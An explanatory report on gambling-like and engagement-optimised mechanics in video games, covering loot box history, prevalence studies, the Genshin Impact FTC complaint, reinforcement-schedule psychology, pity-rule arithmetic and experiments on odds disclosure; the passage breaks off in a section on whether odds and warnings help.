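# Engagement-optimised and gambling-like mechanics in games, and how generative AI could amplify them

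## What these mechanics are and how games earn money from them

Gambling-like mechanics in video games are features that sell players a chance at a random reward. Engagement-optimised mechanics are features that a company designs, or that software adjusts automatically, to raise engagement (how much and how often people play), whether or not the player benefits. Both are common in free-to-download games, and psychologists, gambling researchers and consumer regulators have been examining them since the late 2010s. Generative AI models learn patterns from very large collections of existing material and use them to produce text, code, images, sound or whole playable games from instructions. This matters for games that depend on a steady supply of new characters, events and offers.

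### From selling a game once to selling inside it

For decades, players paid once for a finished game, first in a shop and later as a download. Small extra purchases appeared in the 2000s. *Adolescents and loot boxes* gives as early examples the doubloons that players of *Puzzle Pirates* could buy in 2005 and the decorative horse armour sold in the role-playing game *Oblivion* in 2006. Free-to-play companies give the game away and earn money from what players buy inside it, such as outfits, stronger characters, shorter waits, or a chance at something rare. Internet Policy Review's *Gaming the mind* describes the change as one from "Game as a Product" to "Game as a Service".

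Staff keep changing a free-to-play game after release by adding events and offers and adjusting settings, which the industry calls live operations. They guide this work by tracking retention, the share of players who keep playing, and churn, the share who stop for a defined period. The download is free, many players never pay, and a small minority supplies most of the revenue. The company therefore has to keep many players long enough for some of them to start paying.

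The fantasy game *Genshin Impact*, released in September 2020, is a large example, and it is unusually well documented because the US government sued its publisher. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2025), filed at the request of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, puts downloads at over 120 million and gross income from in-game sales at over $4 billion, or about $33 per download of a free game. The complaint contains one side's allegations, and the case ended in a settlement in which the publisher, Cognosphere (trading as HoYoverse), agreed to pay $20 million, according to PC Gamer's *FTC says Genshin Impact deceived children*. The complaint is still the most detailed public description of an in-game shop, including its prices.

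### One day in a free-to-play game

For example, a player is a few weeks into a free fantasy game on her phone. The game is a composite, with several parts taken from *Genshin Impact*.

When a player opens a game in the morning, she gets a small gift called a daily login reward. The gifts improve as she builds a streak, a run of consecutive days that she loses if she misses one, and a calendar shows what she will get tomorrow. HoYoverse ran a calendar of daily check-in rewards on HoYoLAB, its social network for players, and delivered the rewards inside the game. *Heavy spenders in digital games* reports that players often compare collecting daily rewards to work but still try to collect them regularly.

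In a game with an energy timer, each level uses some energy, which refills at a fixed rate. A player who runs out after twenty minutes can either wait some hours or pay for a refill. *Problem mobile gaming* groups limited lives and forced waits under the term "artificial obstacles", features that slow players' progress and so give them a reason to pay. Energy can be plentiful early on, when newcomers hardly notice the limit.

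The home screen advertises a limited-time event, a set of challenges with its own rewards. The event closes in nine days. The battle pass beside it is a track of rewards that she unlocks step by step by playing. She paid for it at the start of the season and loses any rewards she has not reached when the season ends, so she has to keep playing to get anything for her money.

In the evening she visits the shop because the event has added a new hero. He can't be bought directly. She can get him only from a loot box, a virtual container, bought or earned, whose contents the game picks at random. It may look like a chest, a card pack or a prize wheel. Gacha games, first common in Japan, use an equivalent mechanic in which players pay for random draws, or "pulls", of characters and items. Research and regulation deal mostly with paid loot boxes, which players buy with real money, either directly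 or through a virtual currency. "Loot box" on its own means the paid kind.

Virtual currency consists of coins or gems that players buy with real money and spend inside the game. *Genshin Impact* has several layers of it. According to the complaint's price list, players buy Genesis Crystals in packs ranging from 60 for $0.99 to 6,480 for $99.99. They swap the crystals one for one into Primogems, a second currency that they can also earn slowly by playing, and then swap 160 Primogems for one "Wish", the token that pays for a single draw. A draw costs between $2.42 and $2.66, depending on the pack. The packs do not divide evenly into draws. For example, $4.99 buys 300 crystals, which is enough for one draw but 20 short of a second. The U.S. Department of Justice argued that these conversions mislead players, especially children and teenagers, about how much they are spending.

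Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, wrote that each draw in a typical event had a 0.3% chance of producing the featured hero and a 0.3% chance of producing a different top-rarity, or five-star, hero. At those odds alone, a player would go 90 draws without any five-star hero about 58% of the time. A pity rule prevents this by guaranteeing a rare item, or making one more likely, after a set number of failed draws. According to the law firm Reed Smith's account of the case, *Genshin Impact* guarantees a five-star hero by the ninetieth draw, but half the time it is not the featured one, and the player may need up to 90 more draws. At worst, she therefore needs 180 draws, which cost between about $435 and $480 if she pays for all of them.

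*Gaming the system* (Xiao, Henderson and colleagues, 2021) describes two forms of pity rule. In the game *Arknights*, nine failures guarantee a better item in the tenth box. In the other form, only players who buy ten boxes at once get the guarantee. Disclosed pity rules appeared in 65.9% of the Chinese games with loot boxes that the paper examined, and in 34.7% of the British ones examined in *What are the odds?* The real shares of games with pity rules may be higher because developers can use them without disclosing them, as the makers of the card game *Hearthstone* did until players worked out the rule from large samples of their own purchases.

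The new hero is stronger, so buying him is a pay-to-win purchase, which gives the paying player an advantage in play. If he only looked different, the purchase would be cosmetic. According to the complaint, HoYoverse described *Genshin Impact* as "pay to win" in a presentation to a gaming platform.

After she closes the game, her phone buzzes at ten o'clock with an unprompted notification saying that her energy is full again and the hero leaves in nine days. One example of harmful behavioural design in *Don't Gamble With Children's Rights* is continuous notifications that bring people back when they do not want to play.

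### Selling chance and holding attention

These mechanics fall into two groups. Companies use loot boxes, gacha draws and their pity rules to sell chance, which makes these mechanics gambling-like whether or not a country's law treats them as gambling. Login rewards, streaks, energy timers, limited-time events, battle passes and notifications hold players' time and attention. The European age-rating body PEGI (2026) made much the same distinction when it revised its criteria in June 2026. One new category, "paid random items", covers card packs, gacha systems and keys that open random items. Another, "play-by-appointment", covers daily quests, login streaks, battle passes whose rewards expire, and games in which players can lose what they already own by staying away. Virtual currency and pay-to-win advantages fit neither group because companies use them to sell both chance and time.

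The groups overlap. A free draw, for example, can be both a login reward and a sample of the paid product. HoYoverse gives players a limited number of free draws, some for logging in or completing tasks. The U.S. Department of Justice pointed out that these draws introduce players to opening loot boxes and give them a reason to keep coming back.

Randomness in a game is not necessarily a problem. In many role-playing games, a defeated monster drops a random item, which might be a better sword or nothing useful. If the player bought the game once and the company sells no extra drops, nobody can lose money on the outcome, and surprise is part of the fun. Unpredictable rewards can still keep someone playing late into the night, for reasons psychologists were studying long before video games existed.

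A third label, dark pattern, can apply to mechanics in both groups. It means a design that steers people into choices against their own interests by deceiving, pressuring or obstructing them. The designer Harry Brignull coined the term for tricks in websites and apps, and an article in *Internet Policy Review* extends it to whole game systems, such as software that adjusts difficulty to push players towards a purchase. A login reward that gives what it promises isn't deceptive, but a long streak can still put pressure on a child. Such designs are common in children's software. *Prevalence and Characteristics of Manipulative Design in Mobile Applications Used by Children* examined 133 apps and found that 60 used lures such as daily rewards or trophies to prolong play.

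### From capsule toys to full-price games

Gacha takes its name from gashapon, Japanese vending machines that dispense random toys in plastic capsules. Online role-playing games already routinely rewarded players with random loot for fighting monsters. In June 2004, the Japanese version of the online game *MapleStory* combined the two ideas by selling ¥100 tickets that players could use at a "Gachapon" machine in the game world. This is the earliest known paid loot box.

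The Chinese game *ZT Online* followed in 2007. Many players in Asia used internet cafés or pirated copies, so selling games earned little. *ZT Online* was free to play and sold boxes with random contents, and within a year its company reported monthly revenue above $15 million. *Puzzle & Dragons*, a Japanese gacha game released in 2011, became the first mobile game to earn more than $1 billion.

Western companies took up the idea at about the same time, and some put it into games that people had already paid for. Electronic Arts added packs of random footballer cards to *FIFA 09* in March 2009. Valve put locked crates into the shooter *Team Fortress 2* in 2010 and sold the keys. After *Overwatch* succeeded in 2016, loot boxes spread through full-price games until November 2017, when *Star Wars Battlefront II* angered players so much that governments began to look into the practice. Many developers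 then switched to battle passes, which rely on regular play rather than chance.

On phones, by contrast, the share of the UK's 100 highest-grossing iPhone games with loot boxes rose from 59% in 2019 to 77% in 2021. Part of the rise came from better detection, since the earlier study had missed some minor or hidden boxes, but *What are the odds?* also attributes it to more games selling them.

### How common loot boxes are

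Published figures run from 2% to 93%. They do not contradict one another, because the people counting drew on very different sets of games.

*Beneath the label* (Xiao, 2023) contains the lowest published figure. PEGI told Xiao that 2 to 3% of all the console and PC games it rates have loot boxes. The equivalent North American body, the Entertainment Software Rating Board, gave its loot box label to 21 of 698 entries (3.0%) in the year to September 2022. Both figures count every rated release once, however many people play it, and the few games with loot boxes include some of the biggest, such as Electronic Arts' football series. PEGI's figure also has gaps, since neither Apple's iPhone store nor Steam, the dominant PC store, uses its ratings.

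In *The prevalence of loot boxes in mobile and desktop games*, Zendle, Meyer and Cairns (2020) found loot boxes in 18 of the 50 most popular games on Steam, or 36%. The sample is small, so the uncertainty is wide, from 24% to 49%. Steam published no ranking, so they took the titles from SteamSpy, a site that estimates ownership, and watched recordings or played until they could tell whether each game sold random items. The figure is higher when each game is weighted by its number of players. *The changing face of desktop video game monetisation* did this with historical records from Steam. According to the summary in *No effect of short term exposure to gambling like reward systems*, 5.3% of players were exposed to loot boxes in 2010 and 71.2% in 2019. Exposure here means playing a game that contains loot boxes, and many of those players will never have bought one.

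The highest figures come from lists of the top-earning mobile games. Xiao and colleagues found loot boxes in 91 of the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games in mainland China, on a June 2020 list. *Better than industry self-regulation* (Xiao and Park, 2025) found them in 90 of 100 in South Korea in March 2024, and three more games carried a loot box label in Google's store. The newest count, in *Warning! Poor Compliance with Loot Box Probability Disclosure and Warning Regulations* (Huang, Xiao and Xiong, 2026), found them in 93 of 100 in Taiwan in September 2025. British shares are a little lower, at 83% and 81% in the two 2024 samples examined in *Non-compliance with and non-enforcement of UK loot box industry self-regulation* (Xiao and Lund, 2025).

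These lists rank games by revenue, and a mechanic that earns well pushes a game up the ranking. They are a good guide to where the money in mobile gaming comes from, but a poor guide to the average game among the hundreds of thousands available. Leon Xiao worked on all four studies, so they share a method and its weakness. In the more recent ones, a researcher plays each game for up to an hour and misses any loot box that unlocks later, so Xiao and Lund treat their own figures as too low.

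Almost all of these games are rated as suitable for children. Zendle and colleagues found loot boxes in 58 top-earning Android games, and 54 of those had an age rating of 12 or lower.

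## Why unpredictable rewards keep people playing and paying

Researchers usually explain the pull of loot boxes with a theory from animal experiments. Animals repeat actions that are followed by rewards. The schedule of reinforcement, the rule that decides which actions earn a reward, affects how fast an animal works and how long it continues after the rewards stop. Researchers also use ideas about surprise, loss and price to explain the pull. Much of the evidence comes from pigeons, rats and casino gamblers, so it suggests but doesn't prove how players will behave.

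### Schedules of reinforcement

*Schedules of Reinforcement* (Ferster and Skinner, 1957) describes several years of experiments in which hungry pigeons pecked a lit key for grain. On a fixed-ratio schedule, the grain came after a set number of pecks. On a variable-ratio schedule, the number changed unpredictably around an average, so the bird could not tell which peck would bring grain. Interval schedules rewarded the first peck after a fixed or varying period of time.

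Ferster and Skinner rewarded a pigeon after a varying number of pecks, from 1 to 720, with an average of 360. On a good day the bird pecked about seven times a second, though on a bad day it once stopped for over an hour. When they changed the rule to require exactly 360 pecks every time, the bird began to pause after each reward, and in the last 70 minutes of its third session under the new rule it pecked only 250 times. The long pauses went away when the varying rule returned. Since the average number of pecks per reward never changed, the pauses seem to have come from predictability. Under the fixed rule, a bird that has just eaten is always 360 pecks from its next reward, whereas under the varying rule the next peck might bring food.

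The fast pecking on variable-ratio schedules might have been caused simply by more frequent food, because a bird that pecks faster on such a schedule also eats more often. To test this, Ferster and Skinner wired pairs of boxes together. The lead bird's food depended on how many times it pecked. Each time it earned grain, its partner's next peck also produced grain, however few pecks the partner had made. Both birds could therefore eat equally often, yet by the fourth session in one pair, the lead bird made two to three pecks a second and its partner less than one. In the only other pair, the lead bird slowed until it stopped earning food, and the experimenters had to put it back on an interval schedule before trying again. The experiment supports the idea that basing rewards on the number of responses speeds up responding, but it used only two pairs of birds.

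The experimenters had to lengthen the pigeons' odds in steps, and a bird gave up if the odds became too long. Free-to-play games often begin generously too. The Norwegian Consumer Council's *Insert Coin* (2022), a critical study of two games with loot boxes, describes large starting gifts that give way to waiting and repetitive tasks. One of the two, the mobile game *Raid: Shadow Legends*, gives newcomers better odds for a limited time. This resembles the pigeons' training, but businesses also commonly use free samples to attract customers. Skinner himself applied the idea of early luck to lotteries in a satirical letter of 1977, which Knapp (1997) recounts in *Behaviorism and Public Policy*. He proposed replacing taxes with lotteries, with schools selling children tickets at very favourable odds in kindergarten and worse odds each year after that.

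Skinner called the variable-ratio schedule "the heart of all gambling devices and systems" (*Cumulative Record. Chapter 10*, B. F. Skinner Foundation, 2022). Knapp points out that, strictly speaking, slot machines follow a different schedule. In the laboratory, the experimenter draws the required number of pecks from a list with a largest value (720 for the pigeon above), so the chance of a reward rises with every unrewarded peck. A slot machine has the same chance of paying out on every pull, which psychologists call a random-ratio schedule. Plain loot boxes are random-ratio too. A loot box with a pity rule is closer to the pigeon's schedule, because a long enough run of failures improves the player's chances. Writers on gambling often use "variable ratio" for both schedules, as Skinner did.

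### Why the behaviour outlasts the rewards

A pigeon rewarded with grain for every peck soon stops pecking when the grain stops, but one rewarded unpredictably continues for much longer. Psychologists call this the partial reinforcement extinction effect, where "extinction" means the fading of a behaviour that is no longer rewarded. After long training with a reward every 173 pecks on average, one of Ferster and Skinner's pigeons pecked about 5,000 more times at its usual speed without a reward.

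*Affective–associative two-process theory* offers one explanation, based on the number of expected rewards that fail to arrive. If every peck used to bring a reward, ten unrewarded pecks are ten missing rewards, but if only one peck in 173 did, 5,000 unrewarded pecks are only about 29 missing rewards. Similarly, if an item has a 1% chance per draw, a player who has failed 50 times has missed half of one expected reward, which is very little evidence that anything has changed.

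*Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*, a paper on behavioural therapy for autism, gives two older explanations. According to frustration theory, the animal learns to keep going while frustrated because doing so has led to rewards before. According to sequential theory, the animal links runs of failures with the rewards that followed them, so another run becomes a sign that a reward is coming. In a game, either process would make a player more likely to draw again during a losing streak.

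Ferster and Skinner's records show more persistence after variable-interval training, in which rewards come at unpredictable times, than after variable-ratio training. One bird that had been on a variable-interval schedule made 18,000 pecks at a slowly falling rate, while the variable-ratio birds stopped fairly abruptly. If people behaved the same way, the habit of opening a game for surprise gifts at irregular hours might last longer than the habit of paying for draws.

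The evidence on people is more limited. *Why are Some Games More Addictive than Others*, a study of slot-machine play, reports that frequent gamblers take longer than recreational ones to stop responding after partial reinforcement, and it repeats an earlier judgement that the evidence is sparse. The paper suggests that years of gambling may have made the frequent gamblers more persistent, but people who are slow to give up may instead be more likely to become frequent gamblers.

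### Surprise and near misses

Schedules describe what an animal does and leave open what happens inside it. The leading candidate is reward prediction error, the difference between the reward that arrives and the reward the animal expected. In the simplest model, the expectation V moves part of the way towards each result r:

new V = V + α × (r − V)

Here α is a learning rate between 0 and 1, and the term in brackets is the prediction error. Suppose a box has a 10% chance of holding an item worth 10 points to the player. Her expectation settles around 1, so each win is a surprise of about +9 and each failure a disappointment of about −1. These surprises continue however long she plays. If the box always held a 1-point item, her expectation would also settle at 1, but the surprises would stop.

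This does not yet explain overspending, because one surprise of +9 cancels nine disappointments of −1, so the player's expectation of 1 is correct. She would overvalue the box if, for example, she learned more from wins than from failures. If α is twice as large for wins as for failures, her expectation settles at about 1.8, and she would pay up to 80% more than the box is worth to her. Experiments on players are needed to test whether loot box buyers learn in this lopsided way.

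Writing about loot boxes often mentions dopamine because some brain cells release it in short bursts that follow the size of a prediction error. The Norwegian Consumer Council presumes that the makers of *FIFA 22* designed its pack-opening animations to trigger dopamine, but it offers no measurements. According to *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*, the burst that follows a reward cue varies with the probability of the reward, so a cue for a 1% item should produce a weaker burst than a cue for a certain one. This does not fit the popular story. Physiologists have also linked a slower dopamine signal to uncertainty, and that signal may matter more here. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* treats the brain findings as compatible with the behavioural explanations above, not as a replacement for them.

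Some animal evidence suggests that uncertain rewards have lasting effects. In *Chronic exposure to a gambling-like schedule of reward predictive stimuli*, rats reacted more strongly to amphetamine, a stimulant that acts on dopamine, after 15 days of uncertain rewards. The paper warns that such experiments cannot show whether such reward schedules are good models of gambling.

A near miss is a losing result that looks close to a win, such as two matching symbols on a slot machine with the third just off the line. In a game of skill, a near miss can be a sign that the player is doing well, as when a dart lands beside the bullseye, but in a random draw it doesn't help predict the next result. One theory is that people respond to near misses in random draws as they would in a game of skill. Another is that near misses produce some of the excitement of a win because they use the same lights and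 sounds. These ideas come from research on gambling machines, where the findings are mixed.

Loot boxes can produce near misses in several ways. In *Raid*, a player who opens a box sees the character's silhouette and a colour showing its rarity before the game reveals who it is. In *Genshin Impact*, a player can win a top-rarity hero who is not the featured one. One *FIFA 22* pack had a stated 8.8% chance of containing a footballer rated 87 or higher, but in October 2021 the cheapest 87-rated card sold for under 12,000 of the game's coins and the most expensive card, rated 94, for about 12 million. The wrong hero may not work as a near miss, though, because he has some use in the game and a player may see him as a consolation prize.

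### The arithmetic of a draw

Suppose an item has a 1% chance per draw and each draw costs $2. If every draw is independent of the others, the number of draws a player needs follows a geometric distribution, which describes the wait for a first success in repeated tries with the same chance p. To succeed on exactly draw n, she has to fail n − 1 times and then win:

P(N = n) = (1 − p)^(n − 1) × p

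If each draw has probability p of winning, the chance of still having nothing after n draws is (1 − p)^n, and the average wait is 1/p. At 1%, the average is 100 draws, or $200. Waits vary widely, and a minority of very long ones pulls the average up. Half of players need 69 draws or more. After 100 draws, 37% still have nothing (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37), and about one in ten needs 230 draws or more.

If each draw has an independent 1% chance of success, the number of draws needed follows a geometric distribution, and past failures don't reduce the expected number remaining. A player who has failed 200 times still needs 100 more draws on average, the same as someone who has just started.

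A pity rule changes this. Suppose the game guarantees the item on draw 90. The average is now the sum of the chances that a player has to make each draw. She certainly makes draw 1, makes draw 2 with a chance of 0.99, and so on up to draw 90:

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99^89 = (1 − 0.99^90) / 0.01 ≈ 60

| A 1% item at $2 a draw | No guarantee | Guarantee at draw 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of draws | 100 ($200) | 60 ($119) |
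| Half of players have it by | draw 69 ($138) | draw 69 ($138) |
| Share with nothing after 89 draws | 41% | 41% |
| Cost for the unluckiest tenth | $460 or more | $180 |

The guarantee lowers the average cost by 40%, but 41% of players who keep going until they get the item still pay the full $180. It doesn't help anyone who stops earlier. A player with $60 to spend has a 26% chance of getting the item with or without the guarantee.

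Real odds can be much longer. In January 2022, one *FIFA 22* pack cost about €20 and gave a 1.3% chance of a card from the "Team of the Year" promotion. The Norwegian Consumer Council calculated that getting any card from the promotion would take 77 packs on average, or around €1,400. By the formula above, 27% of buyers would still have none after 100 packs. The game mainly advertised the card of the French striker Kylian Mbappé, one of 11 in the promotion. If all 11 were equally likely, getting his card would take 847 packs on average and cost roughly €13,500. The council thinks the true figure is higher, because earlier research on opened packs suggests that better cards are rarer.

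According to Knapp, Skinner observed that a man who cannot sell his car to one person for $3,000 may still sell 3,000 people a $1 chance to win it, if they have been rewarded for taking chances before.

One of the loot boxes in *Raid*, the Void shard, has a 0.5% chance of giving a top-tier character, and by the council's description the chance rises to 5.5% after 200 failures. At those odds, players need about 133 shards on average, or roughly €3,300. The council puts the average at about 220 shards, or €5,500, but that is the average only for the 37% of players who fail 200 times.

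Collecting a set is a different problem. With ten equally likely items, the first box always holds something new. When a player has nine of them, only one box in ten helps, so the last item alone takes ten boxes on average. For a set of m items, the average total is:

m × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m)

Collecting a full set of items from random boxes is the coupon collector's problem. If the set has ten equally likely items, a player needs about 29 boxes on average to complete it. The first five items take between six and seven boxes and the last five take nearly 23, so a player who judges the remaining cost by her early progress will badly underestimate it.

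### Chasing, sunk costs and the pity rule

Gamblers who chase their losses keep betting to win them back. *Associations between alcohol consumption and spending on gambling like mechanisms* (East, Sauer and colleagues, 2025) describes a loot box version, in which a player buys box after box because of the gambler's fallacy, here the mistaken belief that the next box is more likely to hold the prize. The sunk cost fallacy, letting money or time already spent decide what to do next, also encourages players to keep buying. The Norwegian Consumer Council argues that games exploit this fallacy by letting players put in many hours before pressuring them to pay.

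East and colleagues write that a player's chance of a rare item does not accumulate. That is true of a plain loot box but not of one with a pity rule, which many games have. In the $2 example, a player with 80 failures behind her needs at most ten more draws, and on average 9.6, or $19. Without the guarantee, she would still have to spend another $200 on average. Her belief that she is nearly there is correct only in games with a pity rule, but she may carry it over to games without one.

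Pity rules also mean that a player who keeps drawing because of what she has already spent isn't necessarily irrational, since her failed draws have bought progress towards the guarantee. If she wants the item, finishing for $19 is a good deal at that point. But stopping halfway becomes expensive. After 60 failures she needs another $52 on average, and if the game resets the count when an event ends, she has to spend it before then or lose her progress.

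### Fear of loss and the blurred price

Loss aversion is the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky made it part of prospect theory, their 1979 account of how people choose under risk. It may explain why a streak works better than a plain daily gift. A player who skips day 30 misses that day's reward and also loses the progress she made over the previous 29 days.

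Expiring offers create the same pressure. *FIFA 22* sold its promotional packs for only 24 hours at a time, and during some events it released batches of up to 100,000 packs with a live count of how many were left. Players who do nothing can fall behind, because stronger cards keep appearing. In *FIFA 21*, the basic Cristiano Ronaldo card traded for around 2 million coins at launch and for less than 150,000 by the following May. Players start again without their cards when the next year's game comes out.

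A $2 loot box draw with a 1% chance of success will almost certainly fail, so loss aversion should discourage people from buying it. Prospect theory explains why they still do. People give small chances more weight than they deserve, which is also why they buy lottery tickets. Virtual currency may also make the loss easier to accept by moving it earlier. The player spends money once, when she buys a bundle of points, and each later draw only reduces a number on the screen.

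As in *Genshin Impact*, the bundles seldom match the prices. In the Norwegian Consumer Council's *FIFA 22* example, a player buys 2,200 points for a pack that costs 2,000. The 200 left over are useless until she buys more, and after ten rounds they add up to one extra pack. Players can rarely get a refund on leftover currency, so they must waste it or top it up, and loss aversion favours topping up. Separately, the council asks companies to keep different types of in-game currency apart so that players understand what they are spending. *Insert Coin* examined screens and prices, which shows that the designs fit these biases, but it did not test how much more people spend because of them.

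### How far the comparison with slot machines goes

Several psychologists think loot boxes work like gambling. Drummond, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Loot box spending is associated with greater distress*, write that the two share the same structural and psychological characteristics. They are most alike in what happens on screen. The player pays, waits a moment without knowing the result, and then sees a display that is bigger for more valuable prizes. In *FIFA 22*, a highly rated footballer walks on and poses to triumphant music. *Raid* announces other players' rare wins to everyone, much as people on a casino floor can hear when someone hits a jackpot.

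The similarity in pace is more doubtful. A player can open a box with one click, without going to a shop and, in the EU, without the 14-day right of withdrawal that covers many online purchases. But *FIFA 22* limited its best promotional pack to 12 purchases in 24 hours, and *Raid* sold at most 55 Void shards a month. Speed also may not be essential to gambling's appeal. *Understanding the psychology of mobile gambling* notes that lotteries are among the most popular forms of gambling even though players often wait a long time between draws.

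The prizes differ more. A slot machine pays money, which the gambler can bet again, while most games keep their items inside a closed economy. East and colleagues cite a study of mainstream games with loot boxes from 2016 and 2017, in which about a quarter of the games let players turn their winnings into cash. Players who cannot cash out cannot win their money back, so they can only chase the item. But a loot box nearly always contains something, and the player can use it for months. In *Raid*, players can use even weak characters to improve stronger ones. The company decides how long items remain usable. When Niantic announced the closure of *Harry Potter: Wizards Unite* in November 2021, it told players that it would not refund their purchases.

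An unpredictable reward schedule does not by itself show that an activity is harmful. Skinner said that unpredictable rewards also sustain hunting, fishing, scientific research and writing, and that they explained his own devotion to his laboratory. According to Knapp, Skinner objected to gambling because it ties people to repetitive behaviour that leads to nothing useful. Defenders of a game could answer that its draws are a small part of an activity that also involves skill, stories and friends. That answer is weaker for a game like *Raid*, which the council describes as little more than a platform for selling things.

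Money stays desirable after a win, but a player who has just drawn the one hero they wanted may have no reason to draw again until the next hero arrives. Players should spend more after a lucky draw if the reward strengthens the habit, as it does in the animal experiments, but they should stop if the item satisfies them. Ferster and Skinner kept their pigeons hungry throughout, so we can't tell from their results which happens in a game.

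## Experiments on how players respond

Psychologists have tested whether a lucky draw makes players want another or leaves them satisfied. Economists have tested how much more people will pay for a random prize when the seller changes how it looks. Most sessions last less than an hour and use small sums that the researchers provide. By assigning a feature at random, researchers can show that it changes a reaction or a choice within minutes, which a survey cannot do, but they cannot show lasting harm this way.

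### Rare rewards and the urge to open another box

Larche, Chini and colleagues (2019), in *Rare Loot Box Rewards Trigger Larger Arousal and Reward Responses*, showed Canadian students 49 short videos of loot boxes opening in the shooter *Overwatch*. All the students played the game and had recently opened one of its boxes. The best item in the box was "rare" (the lowest grade possible for a best item) in 29 videos, "epic" in 15 and "legendary" in five.

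In the first experiment, 47 students rated their urge to open another box from 0 to 100. The average was 25 after a rare box, 33 after an epic one and 44 after a legendary one. A second experiment with 40 students found the same pattern (33, 40 and 56) and added physical measures. The students paused longer before clicking onwards as the boxes got better, from 4.9 seconds to 5.7, much as slot machine players pause longer after bigger wins. Their fingers sweated more and they clicked harder after legendary boxes, but neither measure differed between rare and epic boxes. Sweating also began to rise while the box was still shaking, before the students could see its contents.

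The students watched someone else's boxes, won nothing and could not buy any, so the ratings measure desire rather than purchases. Legendary boxes were also the rarest in the set, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the items' value from that of surprise. The results favour the idea that a win strengthens the urge to continue, but watching a stranger win does not satisfy a player's own desire.

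### Near misses

The phone game *Candy Crush Saga* gives players a limited number of moves to clear each level and tells those who narrowly fail how close they came. In *The Candy Crush Sweet Tooth* (Larche, Musielak and Dixon, 2016), students played the real game for 30 minutes, and 56 produced complete data. The researchers counted a loss as a near miss if the player was within three moves of winning.

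Players' hearts beat faster before near misses than before ordinary losses, and players found near misses more frustrating. They also reported a stronger urge to continue after near misses, but the difference was only about 0.4 points on a scale from 2 to 14 and was borderline statistically significant. Skin conductance, a measure of sweating, did not differ. The urge to play was no stronger after a win than after a loss, and the researchers suggest that finishing a level may be a natural stopping point.

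The researchers could not randomly assign wins and near-wins because the game determined them. Students who came close may already have been more absorbed in playing. *Candy Crush* is also partly a game of skill, so a close loss can give players useful information.

Scratch cards are closer to loot boxes because the buyer has no influence on the result, but findings on them conflict. In the first experiment of *Reinforcing Small Wins and Frustrating Near-Misses*, near misses raised arousal (bodily excitement) and frustration but not the urge to continue. The researchers thought they might have missed the urge because they asked about it only after people had finished their cards. A later scratch card study, *Increased Urge to Gamble Following Near-Miss Outcomes May Drive Purchasing Behaviour*, reported a stronger urge. Loot box players also recognise near misses. In the interview study *It's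 the Attraction of Winning That Draws You in*, one British player described a theatrical reveal that seemed to promise the footballer Ronaldo and ended with "oh, no it's some bum". This kind of interview can't establish whether he bought more packs as a result.

### Hidden odds and visible winners

Better evidence on paying comes from experiments that reduce the loot box to a lottery. Cordes, Dertwinkel-Kalt and Werner (2024), in *What Drives Demand for Loot Boxes?*, asked 617 British adults for the most they would pay for each of five lotteries. Each lottery had a 1% chance of a jackpot, set between 100 and 180 coins, and a 9% to 49% chance of 10 coins. Otherwise it paid nothing. A typical one, with a 29% chance of 10 coins and a 1% chance of 140, is worth 4.3 coins on average. One participant in six could receive real money, under rules that made it costly to overstate or understate the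 price.

The researchers randomly assigned people to one of four presentations. One group saw the full odds. A second saw only the combined chance of winning either prize, such as a 30% chance of 10 or 140 coins, without seeing how rare the 140 was. *Apex Legends*, a shooter, similarly publishes odds only for whole tiers of items. A third group saw the full odds and the five best results from 400 draws, to imitate games that announce other players' wins. The fourth saw the combined chance and the best results.

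In *Deceptively Framed Lotteries in Consumer Markets*, Dertwinkel-Kalt, Normann and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment as a market, with 401 people selling lotteries to another 401. The sellers chose how to present the lotteries.

| What buyers saw | Rise in average bid, Cordes and colleagues | Rise in average bid, Dertwinkel-Kalt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Full odds and the best past results | 43% | 29% |
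| Combined odds only | 45% | 58% |
| Combined odds and the best past results | 100% | 82% |

*The comparison in each column is with buyers who saw only the full odds.*

Hiding the odds clearly raised bids in both experiments. Showing past winners beside the full odds had a weaker effect in the second experiment, which could be due to chance. Buyers in that experiment saw whatever presentation their seller had picked, so comparing the presentations is less clean. But the experiment does show what ordinary people do when they stand to gain. Sellers who could use only one of the two tricks used it in 77% to 79% of cases, and sellers who could use either or both used at least one in 91%.

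People seem to have misjudged how likely the jackpot was. Those who saw only the combined odds tended to split them evenly between the jackpot and the small prize. Seeing past winners distracted people from the odds, even when the odds were still on the screen. In the first experiment, the share of answers that correctly put the jackpot at one win in 100 fell from 85% to 62%, although everyone knew that they were looking at the best five results of 400.

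Even buyers with full information overpaid. In the first experiment they bid about 10 coins for lotteries worth 4.3 on average, and in the second they bid nearly 13. Cordes and colleagues treat the fully informed bid as a person's true valuation, so their estimate of overspending is cautious. High bids also do not guarantee sales. In the second experiment, sellers who could not choose how to present their lotteries asked for 24 coins on average, almost double what buyers offered for a plain lottery.

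Some evidence suggests that these bids reflect behaviour outside the laboratory. In the first experiment, the 66 people who said they had ever spent more on loot boxes than they planned bid 20 coins on average, compared with 13 for other participants who knew what loot boxes were.

### Tokens and deadlines

Critics of virtual currency argue that it hides the price, and one experiment partly supports them. Researchers gave 753 British adults £1 each, in pounds or in tokens, and asked how much of it they would pay to open a box that might contain another £1. When one token was worth £1, people offered about 4p more than those using pounds. When 100 tokens were worth £1, the increase disappeared. The likely reason is money illusion, which means reacting to the number on a price rather than its value. It makes 30 tokens at the second rate feel like more than 0.3 of a token at the first, though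 both are worth 30p.

Awkward rates of 93 or 107 tokens to the pound made no difference compared with 100. This weakens the argument that odd exchange rates mislead players, because most games use large numbers too. But participants did not have to buy currency in packs that leave a remainder, convert it twice, or buy it days before spending it. Those features may matter more than the exchange rate.

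The evidence on limited-time offers is weaker. *Adolescents and loot boxes* found a stronger link between spending and gambling problems among players of games whose boxes had limited-time contents, but it is a survey, so it cannot show that deadlines make people spend.

### Whether odds and warnings help

The lottery experiments can also be read in reverse, as tests of odds disclosure, the most common protection. In the first experiment, people who saw the full odds, which added only a few numbers, bid about 30% less than people who saw combined odds.

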